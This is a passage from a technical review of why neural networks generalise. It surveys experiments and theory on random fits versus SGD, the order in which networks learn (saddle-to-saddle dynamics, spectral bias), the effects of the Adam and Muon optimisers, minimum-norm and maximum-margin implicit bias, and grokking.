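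Another problem Peleg and Hein found is that SGD's accuracy depended on its starting weights. They trained 2,000 LeNets with each method on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With a standard choice of starting weights, SGD rose to 96.3%. The change did not affect guess and check, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network changes the size of its outputs but not which class scores highest.

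Large starting weights make the network's outputs large, so once it classifies the training images correctly, the loss and its gradient are already tiny. SGD then almost stops while the boundary between the classes is still close to some training images. With smaller starting weights, SGD keeps moving the boundary further away.

In another test, Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that they had already found by guess and check. The training error was zero at the start, but further training still improved test accuracy in almost every case. At least in this setting, the fits that SGD tends to reach generalise better than typical ones and occupy only a small part of the volume of weights that fit the training data.

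### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of three kinds of network. Widening the layers improved SGD's accuracy but barely changed the accuracy of guess and check or the probability that a random network fitted the data. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Chiang and colleagues had reported that width also helps random networks, but that conclusion depended on how they rescaled the loss, and a different rescaling reversed it.

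Adding layers consistently made guess and check worse, while SGD either stayed the same or got worse. Since depth affected both methods similarly, Peleg and Hein attribute its effect to the architecture. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the training data, which they take as a sign that these networks produce more complex functions. Another possible reason is that extra ReLU layers push random networks toward constant functions, which cannot fit examples from two classes.

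Theorists have since proved results about width and depth for matrix factorisation, a simplified model of learning. The task is to recover a table of numbers from partial information, such as some of its entries, when the table is built from a few patterns. The learner represents the table as a product of matrices, which act like a network's layers. Guess and check generalises worse as the matrices get wider, and gradient descent provably beats it. Adding more matrices improves guess and check.

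Random-matrix theory suggests an explanation. Each entry in the product of two wide random matrices is a sum of many independent terms, and different entries behave almost like independent random numbers, so the known entries give almost no information about the missing ones. Multiplying many random matrices of fixed width stretches one direction far more than the others, so the product is close to a table built from a single pattern, in which a few entries determine the rest. Depth helps here because the target is also built from few patterns. For images, the preference that comes with depth may suit the target less well.

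### Counting the fits for larger training sets

Other researchers estimated volumes instead of guessing weights and reached the opposite conclusion to Peleg and Hein. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) reports that the typical fit of a small network had much higher test accuracy than a normally trained network. Yang and colleagues (2026), whose work Pakman and colleagues summarise, used larger training sets and techniques from molecular simulation. In many of their models, the most common kind of fit generalised as well as or better than the fits found by carefully tuned SGD, though in one case this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

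Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement, and tested amounts in between. To make counting possible, they restricted each weight to −1 or +1, so their base network, with 75,958 weights, has 2^75,958 possible settings. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a material at each energy. It takes a random walk through the settings, flipping a few weights at a time, and keeps a running estimate of how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. Each visit to a combination raises its estimate, and the walk favours moves to combinations with low estimates. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates give their relative volumes. Some runs took more than 600 hours.

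The table gives test accuracies for the base network on ten-class problems. The "random fit" column shows the most common accuracy among settings that fit all the training images. "Gradient descent" uses all of those images at every step.

| Dataset | Training images | Random fit | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST (digits) | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
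| MNIST (digits) | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

As the training set grew from 30 to 300 images, the advantage of both gradient methods over random fits shrank for all three networks on both datasets. Beyond 300 images the trend is less certain, because SGD's lead grew slightly in three of the six cases and its accuracy often varied by several points from run to run. The test accuracies of random fits also clustered more tightly around the most common value as the training set grew.

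Unlike Peleg and Hein, Pakman and colleagues found that wider networks had better random fits, while depth had mixed effects. They attributed these differences to the particular networks and datasets. Weights with only two values may also matter, because gradient descent cannot change them by small amounts. The experimenters had to use a workaround, which may have put gradient descent at a disadvantage.

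### When almost every fit is correct

With enough data, random fits can be perfect, at least under strong assumptions. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, study networks that match the training outputs exactly, which they call interpolators. Let d be the number of weights and c the dimension of the set of weight settings that compute the target function. They prove that a randomly chosen interpolator has zero error on new data, with probability 1, once the number of examples n satisfies

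n ≥ d − c + 1.

The straight line y = ax + b illustrates this. The possible settings of its two weights form a plane. One example imposes one equation, which leaves a line of settings that fit, and a second example leaves only the correct point. Adding a redundant weight gives y = (a₁ + a₂)x + b. The settings now fill a three-dimensional space, but the correct ones form a line, because a₁ can rise while a₂ falls by the same amount. Two examples still rule out every wrong setting. The formula gives three as a sufficient number of examples in both cases, so the redundant weight does not raise that number.

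In general, each new example removes one dimension from the set of wrong settings that still fit the data, while the correct settings always fit. Once the wrong set has fewer dimensions than the correct set, it has no volume by comparison, just as a line has no area, so a random draw from all the settings that fit will land on a correct one.

For networks without nonlinear functions, the theorem requires at most one more example than the target network has weights, however large the trained network is. With nonlinear functions, the requirement grows with the trained network's width, but more slowly than the number of weights does. Suppose the target network has ten inputs, two hidden layers of five neurons and one output. A trained network with hidden layers of 100 neurons has 11,301 weights and needs at most 662 examples. With hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, it has about a million weights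 and needs at most 6,062.

The theorem requires noiseless numerical outputs and a target that the network can represent exactly. The network must also be built from very smooth functions such as tanh, which rules out ReLU. Yoshida and colleagues extend the result to settings where the error is very small instead of zero. Their guess-and-check experiments with linear networks agree with the predicted threshold. For LeNet on MNIST, guess and check would have taken too much computation, so they used the gradient-based optimiser Adam instead. Using Adam assumes part of what is in dispute, although a search without gradients gave largely similar results.

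Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a bound for random fits of ReLU networks that allows for some corrupted labels if a much smaller network fits the rest of the data. The bound still grows with the width and depth of the large network. Both theorems give conditions under which most fits are good, but neither shows that SGD chooses among fits at random.

### Do trained networks forget their initial weights?

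If the bias of random networks carries over into trained ones, some trace of the starting point should survive training. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained networks retain a trace of the overall scale of their initial weights. They trained nine-layer image networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, varying the initial scale between 0.1 and 2.5 and keeping the rest of the training procedure fixed.

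With a small step size and batches of 128 images, SGD's test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, even though every version fitted more than 99.5% of the training data. Training for 5,000 passes through the data barely changed this spread. Under the same conditions, Adam and two other optimisers that adapt the size or direction of their steps had a spread of only four to five percentage points.

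SGD could remove the effect of the starting scale too. Larger steps helped, and adding a penalty on large weights reduced the spread to 0.3 points. With a standard, well-tuned recipe, the spread disappeared and test accuracy reached 94.2%. Das and colleagues conclude that a trained network's bias depends on the whole training procedure, and that fitting the data does not by itself remove the effect of the starting point.

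Even if training erases the effect of the initial weight scale, it need not erase the preference for simple functions. These networks use batch normalisation, which, like layer normalisation, cancels most of the effect of larger weights on the function. Changing the initial scale therefore leaves the function prior largely unchanged and mainly alters how far each training step moves the function. The experiment does show that an unsuitable step size or starting scale can easily make SGD look worse than it is, as happened in the dispute over LeNet.

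### How much credit each ingredient deserves

A rough way to separate the architecture's contribution from the optimiser's is to measure how much of a trained network's improvement over chance a random fit achieves. In Peleg and Hein's experiment with 16 images, where chance is 50%, random fits made about 70% of the improvement that well-tuned SGD made. For Pakman and colleagues' base network on MNIST, random fits made 38% of gradient descent's improvement with 30 images and 83% with 600. In the Gaussian-process comparison with 10,000 images, random fits did slightly better than SGD. By this measure, the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and the architecture accounts for most of the improvement once data are plentiful.

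In the same MNIST experiment, the gap in accuracy shrank with more images, but the ratio of errors grew. Random fits made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. The accuracy gap shrank partly because both methods were getting closer to 100%. The optimiser's contribution was no less important for anyone who needs the last few percentage points.

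Neither measure extends easily to large networks. The biggest network in the volume counts had about 150,000 two-valued weights, and the biggest training set had 600 images. Modern networks are far wider and train on far more data. More data seems to reduce SGD's advantage, but more width increases it in Peleg and Hein's experiments and in matrix factorisation. None of these experiments increased both together to realistic sizes. Training also usually stops well before a large language model predicts all of its training text perfectly, so comparisons among networks that fit their training data exactly may not apply to these models.

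Local volume, the size of the region around a trained network in which its behaviour stays nearly the same, can be estimated for much larger networks. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) found that this region shrinks as a language model trains, and that it is smaller for networks that have overfitted, as the volume hypothesis would suggest. But the size of one region does not give the total volume of good or bad fits. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that good fits could take up more total volume by being numerous, even if each occupies a small region. It also found in experiments that explanations based on volume can fail when data are scarce.

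## In what order do networks learn, and does the order run from simple to complex?

Gradient descent passes through a series of functions on its way to one that fits the training data. If the series runs from simple to complex, and training stops at the first good fit, then the order of learning creates a simplicity bias separate from the bias of random weights. Researchers can derive such an order exactly in a linear network.

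### A linear network with two modes

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks with two layers of weights and nothing nonlinear between them. With one input x and one output, such a network computes bax, where a and b are its two weights. A single weight could do the same job, but training two weights that multiply each other goes differently. Suppose the input has an average square of 1 and its correlation with the correct output is s. The loss is then ½(s − ab)² plus a constant, and gradient descent with small steps follows

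τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is 1 divided by the step size. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so two weights that start near zero barely move at first. If they start equal, their product u = ab obeys

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

While u is small it grows exponentially at a rate of 2s/τ, and it levels off as it approaches s. The result is an S-shaped curve, with a long flat start and then a fast rise. Starting from u₀, the product reaches half its final value at time

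t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1).

Larger networks behave like many copies of this one. The singular value decomposition splits the table of correlations between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two vary together in the data. If the inputs are uncorrelated with one another and the starting weights line up with the modes, the network learns each mode along its own S-curve. Small random starting weights give nearly the same curves.

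For data with two modes, of strengths 3 and 1, the formula gives these times:

| Starting value u₀ of each mode | Strength 3 half learned | Strength 1 half learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56τ | 1.10τ |
| 0.001 | 1.33τ | 3.45τ |
| 0.000001 | 2.49τ | 6.91τ |

With a step size of 0.001, τ is 1,000 steps, so the times in the middle row are about 1,330 and 3,450 steps. In that case, when the strong mode has reached 90% of its final value, the weak one has reached only 3%. For a while the network computes a function with one mode, and later one with two. A network with a single layer of weights doesn't learn the modes in order, because its weights follow τ dw/dt = s − w and both modes are half learned at 0.69τ. The stages therefore come from multiplying layers together, and they become more distinct as the starting weights get smaller.

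The functions a network passes through during training are simple in the sense that they have low rank, meaning they contain few modes. But the order in which the network learns those modes depends only on their strength, so it will learn an intricate pattern of strength 3 before a plain pattern of strength 1.

Saxe and colleagues also trained a network of tanh neurons on one of their tasks and saw similar curves, though they warned that the match probably depends on the task.

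### From one saddle to the next

When a and b are both zero, the gradient is zero, but a small step in the right direction lowers the loss. Such a point is called a saddle. After learning the strong mode, the network stays near a second saddle for a while before it learns the weak one, and the loss curve plateaus. Training that moves from one saddle to the next is said to follow saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

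Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain why the chain tends to run from simple to complex. If the best fit of a one-neuron network is copied into a wider network, with the other neurons set to zero, the wide network computes the same function and its gradient is still zero, so training can stall there. The best fits of small networks therefore reappear as stalling points, usually saddles, inside larger ones. Paths also connect these points. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and work as one. In ReLU networks, neurons with proportional weights likewise stay proportional and work as one. While its weights satisfy such constraints, a wide network behaves like a narrow one. If training stays close to a path of this kind as it leaves each saddle, the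 network gains one or a few working units at each stage.

The relevant measure of complexity is the smallest number of units with which the architecture can express the function. What that means depends on the design:

| Architecture | Unit | What increases during training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | neuron | rank |
| ReLU | neuron | number of kinks in the function |
| Convolutional (such as LeNet) | filter | number of different filters |
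| Self-attention (the part of a transformer that compares positions in a text) | head, one of several comparisons made in parallel | number of heads |

A function that needs few units in one architecture may need many in another, so this measure has no fixed relation to program length.

The results about saddles and paths also hold for deep networks, but the analysis of how training moves between saddles is partly heuristic and covers only two-layer networks, mainly linear networks and a simplified form of self-attention. In the linear case, the network learns in stages because some modes are stronger than others. If all modes are equally strong, it learns them all at once and skips the intermediate ranks.

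In the simplified self-attention, the stages come from small differences between the starting weights. Early growth resembles dv/dt = v², so a head that starts slightly larger gains a large lead. A head that starts at 0.01 reaches 1 at time 99, by which time a head that started at 0.008 has reached only about 0.04. Heads therefore emerge one at a time even when the data give none of them an advantage. Adding heads shortens the plateaus because the highest starting values are then closer together.

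Zhang and colleagues also identify cases without stages. Networks with large random starting weights usually begin too far from the paths. In two-layer tanh networks, small weights line up along one direction early on, but the aligned network does not behave like a single neuron, so nothing leads it to the next saddle.

### How deep nonlinear networks leave the first saddle

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) extends part of this theory to deep nonlinear networks. Along the fastest way out of the saddle at zero, the weights of the deeper layers are close to rank one, and the approximation improves slowly with depth. The first few layers can be more complex, and one small dataset in the paper requires a first layer of rank two. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the narrowest point through which information has to pass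 widens gradually at later saddles.

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) calculates how long the first plateau lasts in networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, when r of the layers start with weights of a small scale ε and the rest start at normal size. With one small layer, the plateau's length does not depend on ε. With two, it grows as the logarithm of 1/ε, and with three or more, as 1/ε^(r−2). With four small layers, for example, starting their weights ten times smaller makes the plateau 100 times longer. Adding layers of normal size changes the plateau's length only by a constant factor.

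Their second result limits the idea of learning in stages. When the network has one output and the target is a sum of several nonlinear features, all the features begin to emerge together, in proportions that the target and the inputs determine in advance. The theory covers only the first escape and requires the target to have some linear correlation with the inputs, which parity lacks.

### Low frequencies before high ones

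Experiments had pointed to an order of learning well before most of this theory existed. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the slow waves first, a tendency they named spectral bias. It did so even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest, so the order did not simply follow the heights of the waves. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) analysed two-layer networks and found that the time to learn a wave grows as the square of its frequency. A wave of frequency 50 would then take about 100 times as long as one of frequency 5.

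Rahaman and colleagues attribute the effect to the size of the weights, because large high-frequency components require large weights and gradient descent enlarges weights only gradually. They also perturbed the weights of trained networks in random directions and found that the high-frequency components deteriorated much more than the low-frequency ones. Functions with strong high-frequency components therefore seem to occupy less volume in weight space, which is consistent with the bias of random ReLU networks toward low frequencies.

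In an experiment on handwritten digits, researchers added wave-shaped noise to the training labels. Low-frequency noise made predictions on new images much worse. With high-frequency noise, the error on new images fell early in training, then rose as the network began to fit the noise.

In later work, better generalisation did not always come with lower frequencies. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found spectral bias in modern image classifiers too. But changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall, and lower frequencies only near the examples of each class.

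The arrangement of the data also affects the order of learning. Rahaman and colleagues showed that high frequencies become easier to learn when the inputs lie along a winding curve, because a function can then change rapidly along the curve while changing slowly across the surrounding space. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) accordingly argues for measuring simplicity relative to the geometry of the data instead of a fixed set of waves.

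### Constants, straight lines and word counts

Many networks first learn the best single answer to give to every input, before they learn to distinguish between inputs. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, proved this for linear networks with constant (bias) terms and suitably symmetric data. They saw the same phase in image networks and in people who learned a similar task over three days.

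Early in training, networks often behave much like linear classifiers. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) measured how much of a network's success at predicting labels a linear classifier could account for. In one task, a network had to tell five of the CIFAR-10 classes from the other five. When the network first matched the linear classifier's performance, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's success, compared with 31% for a random classifier that was equally informative about the labels. The measure only compares predictions on typical images, so the network's boundary between classes need not be straight at this stage.

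Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, studied which properties of images a network uses at each stage of training. They trained networks on artificial copies of the CIFAR-10 training set and tested them on real photographs. The crudest copy kept only the average image of each class and the covariances between pixels. For about the first 50 steps, a network trained on this copy did as well as one trained on real photographs. With more realistic copies, made by two kinds of image generator, the match lasted about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. This suggests that networks use averages and covariances first and more intricate statistics later.

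A network can learn in that order without its function becoming more complex. Refinetti and colleagues also trained a single neuron, which can only separate classes with a flat boundary. It first used the difference between the class averages, then the covariances, then fourth-order statistics. The boundary turned during training but became no more complex.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, summarise the work that followed. In 2024, Belrose and colleagues found U-shaped loss curves on other data, and found that networks grew more sensitive to higher-order statistics as training went on. In 2025, Michaelov and colleagues reported that language models' predictions first track the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, then of triples. Chang and Bergen found that early in training, language models form a small subnetwork that predicts the next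 word from the current one alone. These patterns appear in models of different sizes and designs.

### Simple, or merely frequent?

Biderman and colleagues object to all of these results on the grounds that networks may just learn whatever occurs most often, and simple patterns may happen to occur more often in the data than complex ones. This could happen in the linear network, where a mode's strength depends on both how often its pattern appears and how large the pattern is. A pattern that occurs three times as often can therefore be three times as strong and be learned first, whatever its complexity.

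The objection is hard to dismiss for language. A pair of words can never occur more often than either word in it, so a network that learns single words, then pairs, then triples is also learning frequent patterns before rare ones. The objection is weaker against the sine-wave experiment, where the network learned the slow waves first even though they had smaller amplitudes, so the network itself must favour low frequencies there.

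OpenFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, seems to learn one spatial dimension after another during training. Its early predictions are close to the best possible flattened versions of its final ones. Learning the strongest modes first would produce something similar, but Biderman and colleagues say it is unclear which theory of simplicity bias, if any, predicts OpenFold's behaviour.

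### Does a network keep what it learns first?

An early preference for simple functions may not last until the end of training. In the linear example, both modes eventually reach full strength, and a single-layer network with no learning order ends at the same function. When the data fully determine the function, the learning order affects the result only if training stops early.

The order of learning can matter more when several functions fit the training data. The remaining error drives all further learning, so if the first features learned fit every label, the rest receive almost no gradient. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme case in which every feature predicts the labels perfectly and the trained networks rely on the simplest feature alone.

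Real tasks usually lie between these cases. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the linear classifier explained about as much of the network's performance after the network had fitted every training example as it had before. In a toy problem with a wavy boundary and 10% wrong labels, their network first learned a nearly straight boundary, then the wavy one, and finally one that bent around the wrongly labelled points. The final function was more complex than the intermediate ones, but it still followed the true boundary across most of the space.

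Later in training, the network mainly retains its success on the examples that the early, simple rule got right. It may no longer use the rule itself. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose et al., 2024) found that networks do well early in training on artificial data that share only low-order statistics with the real data, and then lose this ability. So the order of learning can explain why a network still gets easy cases right, but it does not show that the finished network computes the simplest function that fits. Whether gradient descent prefers low-rank solutions among many exact fits is a separate question.

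### A different optimiser, a different order

Most of the theory above assumes plain gradient descent, but large models are generally trained with other optimisers. Adam, long the default, divides the step for each weight by a running measure of how large that weight's recent gradients have been, so weights with small gradients still change about as fast as the others. In the two-mode example, where each mode has its own weights, this would make the modes grow at similar speeds. In ordinary networks each weight contributes to many modes, so the effect is less clear.

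Muon, a newer optimiser used for models such as DeepSeek-V4, removes the differences in speed more directly. It treats each layer's gradient as a table, splits it into modes and gives every mode roughly the same strength before taking a step. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version. Under this version, each weight in the two-mode example grows at a constant rate, so the product ab grows as the square of time and reaches s after a time proportional to √s. The mode of strength 1 finishes first, and the mode of strength 3 takes 1.7 times as long. Muon trains faster because it avoids the saddles, but it also loses the gradual increase in rank.

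In one experiment, each image of a handwritten digit also contained a bright pixel whose position indicated the digit. During training, the SGD network relied on the digit's shape for longer than the Muon network did. When the pixel was moved to contradict the digit, the final SGD network mostly classified images by the digit's shape, while the Muon network mostly used the pixel. Earlier papers had argued that SGD's simplicity bias makes it more prone to such shortcuts than Adam or Muon. Dragutinović and colleagues found that this depends on the pixel's brightness. When the pixel was dim, the digit was the stronger signal and SGD did better. When the pixel was brighter, Muon did better. A single pixel is surely a simpler cue than the shape of a digit, so here too SGD favoured the stronger signal rather than the simpler one.

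Learning one thing at a time can also help a network learn structure that tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues trained small transformers to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, then tested them on steps of −2. The network trained with SGD handled the new step almost as well as the step of 2, which was in its training data, while the one trained with Muon did badly. In a linear task with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. SGD learned the common rule and got the other combinations right, but the simplified Muon memorised the ones in the training data.

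These tasks are small and were designed so that learning a shared rule would help, but they show that the order of learning is not a fixed property of neural networks. They also make the word-count results harder to explain by saddles alone, because language models are usually trained with Adam. The frequencies of words and phrases may explain much of those results. A direct test would train the same large model with each optimiser, but Dragutinović and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to keep SGD stable at that scale.

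## Which of the many exact fits does training choose?

When many weight settings fit the training data exactly, the loss does not distinguish between them. Two properties might explain which one training reaches. Training might favour fits with small weights, as measured by the weight norm, a single number for the overall size of a network's weights. Or it might favour fits that occupy a large volume of weight space, as the volume hypothesis proposes.

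Some results on this question concern trained networks, meaning the weights that gradient descent reaches. Others concern global optima, the weights that minimise the loss plus some penalty, whether or not training can find them. Still others concern the Bayesian posterior, the distribution that guess and check samples from.

### One equation with two unknowns

Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example in which both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example, including (2, 0), (3, −1) and (1, 1). The most common norm, the ℓ2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. It equals 2 for the first pair, about 3.16 for the second and about 1.41 for the third, which has the smallest norm of all the pairs that fit.

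Gradient descent from zero finds (1, 1). Because the two inputs are equal, every step changes both weights by the same amount, so weights that start equal stay equal. If training starts at (−1, 1), the weights keep their difference of 2 and end at (0, 2), the fit nearest to that starting point. In linear regression generally, gradient descent provably ends at the exact fit closest to where it began, as Vardi (2022) explains in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*. Starting from zero therefore gives the minimum-norm fit, even without a penalty on large weights.

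With weights (1, 1), the model adds any two numbers correctly, so it also works on new data. If the true rule had been "double the first input", the same preference would have led to wrong predictions.

The norm that training minimises depends on how the weights enter the model. In one type of diagonal linear network, each weight w is replaced by u² − v², and training adjusts u and v. Vardi reports that training from very small starting values then finds the fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the w's, while training from large starting values finds the fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm. If an exact fit must satisfy 2w₁ + w₂ = 2, the smallest ℓ2 norm is at (0.8, 0.4), but the smallest ℓ1 norm is at (1, 0), which ignores the second input. Minimising the ℓ1 norm tends to give sparse solutions, in which most weights are zero.

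How well an exact fit generalises can depend on which norm it minimises. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, study noiseless regression problems with far more unknown weights than examples, where most of the weights are zero. They blend the ℓ1 norm with one that favours spreading the weights evenly, using a single number κ to set the mix. In the limit of large problems, the solution that minimises the blended norm fits the training data for every κ except possibly 1. But it recovers the true weights exactly only when κ is below 1, and when κ is above 1 its error is as large as if every weight had been set to zero.

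That theorem concerns global optima, but Kur and colleagues also trained diagonal networks. These networks improved more in the last stage of fitting when their starting values favoured sparsity and when the target was sparser. Transformers they trained on modular arithmetic showed a roughly similar pattern.

### The widest margin

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent can keep lowering the usual classification loss by making the weights larger, because the loss falls as the network's scores grow but never reaches zero. The norm of the weights therefore grows without limit, and only their direction, meaning their sizes relative to one another, converges.

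For a linear classifier, Soudry and colleagues proved that the direction of the weights approaches the maximum-margin solution, which places the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training example. Suppose the input (1, 1) belongs to one class and (−1, −1) to the other. Any weights with a positive sum separate them. Weights in the direction (1, 0) put the boundary at a distance of 1 from both examples, and weights in the direction (1, 1) put it at 1.41, the largest distance possible. The maximum-margin solution also has the smallest ℓ2 norm among all weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

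Training approaches this direction slowly. The remaining distance typically shrinks as 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving it can mean training for a million steps instead of a thousand. But Vardi cites a proof by Shamir that a linear classifier reaches a large margin on most of the training examples much earlier, which is enough for it to generalise well.

The theory extends to some nonlinear networks. In a three-layer ReLU network without bias terms, doubling all the weights multiplies the output by eight. In networks with this kind of scaling, if training reaches a low enough loss, the direction of the weights converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. Like a zero gradient in ordinary minimisation, these conditions can hold at a point that isn't even a local optimum, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds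 the largest possible margin. It also assumes gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and doesn't cover networks with residual connections.

Much less is known about nonlinear networks that predict numbers instead of classes. Even for a single ReLU neuron trained from zero, no formula that depends only on the weights can describe which exact fit training finds. The norm is still a rough guide, because the fit that training finds has at most twice the smallest possible norm.

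### When every norm grows

Matrix factorisation, which completes a partly known table using a product of matrices, gives a clearer counterexample. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent from small starting weights finds the completion with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the strengths of the table's modes. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) presents a two-by-two table for which no norm explains the outcome.

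The top row of the table is (x, 1), with x unknown, and the bottom row is (1, 0). The strengths of its two modes always multiply to 1. At x = 0 both are 1. At x = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.099, so the table is nearly rank one. All the standard matrix norms are smallest at x = 0, and minimising any norm keeps x within a bounded range, but the table approaches rank one only as x goes to infinity.

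Gradient flow on a product of two or more matrices often takes the second route. The determinant of the product, which is x times the bottom-right entry minus the product of the two off-diagonal entries, never changes sign during training. With typical random starting weights, it is positive half the time. If it starts positive, x times the bottom-right entry must stay above the product of the off-diagonal entries, which approaches 1 as training fits them. Training also pushes the bottom-right entry to 0, so x has to grow without limit. Every norm therefore goes to infinity as the loss goes to zero, while the rank, measured on a continuous scale, falls toward 1. Razin and Cohen saw the same behaviour in ordinary gradient descent with small steps.

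x goes to infinity only because the table contains a zero, but low rank and small norm can conflict without one. If the bottom-right entry is 0.01, the same argument drives x to at least 100, the value at which the table has rank one, even though x = 0 would give a much smaller norm. Vardi summarises later work as supporting the view that gradient flow in matrix factorisation is a rough method for minimising rank. This agrees with the saddle-to-saddle picture, in which a linear network adds one mode at a time. But gradient flow on two-layer ReLU networks with the squared loss shows no bias toward low-rank weight matrices, at least on small datasets.

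### Weight decay and grokking

Engineers usually control the norm with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared norm to the loss. The effect of weight decay is easiest to see in grokking, which Power and colleagues discovered on small arithmetic tasks. In grokking, a network quickly fits its training examples but does badly on new ones, then begins to generalise long after its training accuracy has stopped changing.

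The model with one equation and two unknowns can grok. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) trained it with weight decay, starting from (−1, 1). Within about ten steps the weights reached roughly (0, 2), which fits the one training example but doesn't add other numbers correctly. Over the next few hundred steps they moved along the line of exact fits to about (1, 1). Near that line, the gradient of the loss is perpendicular to it, so the loss keeps the weights on the line but doesn't resist movement along it. Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, so they move along the line toward the smallest exact fit.

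Musat proved that smooth networks behave the same way in the limit of very small steps and very weak weight decay. After memorisation, they follow the path that reduces the norm fastest while still fitting the data. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. Both results describe the path of training, which can lead to a local rather than global minimum of the norm. In small networks trained on modular addition, Musat found that the actual training steps matched the predicted direction best during the late rise in test accuracy.

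This explains grokking only if the fits that generalise have smaller norms than those that memorise. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that they do on large datasets. A network that memorises has to store each new example, so the norm it needs grows with the dataset, while a network that has learned the general rule already gets new examples right and doesn't need a larger norm. On very small datasets memorising needs the smaller norm, and at some critical size the two norms are equal.

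Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers that added numbers modulo 113. To measure how large a norm memorising requires, they trained networks on random labels, which leave no rule to learn. In these networks, the norm needed to produce a given score for the right answer rose with the number of examples, whereas it stayed the same in networks that had learned the rule.

The account also predicted behaviour that nobody had reported before. If a network that has already grokked continues training on a dataset below the critical size, memorising becomes the more efficient solution and the network should lose its ability to generalise. In experiments, test accuracy fell from 100% to near zero once the remaining dataset was small enough. The size at which it fell did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as the account predicts, because weight decay of any strength favours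 the more efficient solution. The account also predicted that near the critical size a network might end up with a mixture of the two solutions, and at least six of 200 training runs did settle at intermediate test accuracy. The collapse is the hardest of these results for a rival account to explain, because the network had already learned the right rule and nothing in the smaller dataset contradicted it.

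### Does generalising require small weights?

Networks can grok without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues call the biggest limitation of their explanation. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay while their norms rose throughout training. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) lists similar cases and concludes that a falling norm is not necessary for grokking.

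These cases refute the claim that the total norm has to fall. They are weaker evidence against the claim that training favours solutions needing little norm for a given score. Maximum-margin theory predicts that, without weight decay, a classifier's norm grows forever while its weights turn toward the direction that produces large scores with the least norm. A rising total norm therefore doesn't show whether the norm needed per unit of score went up or down.

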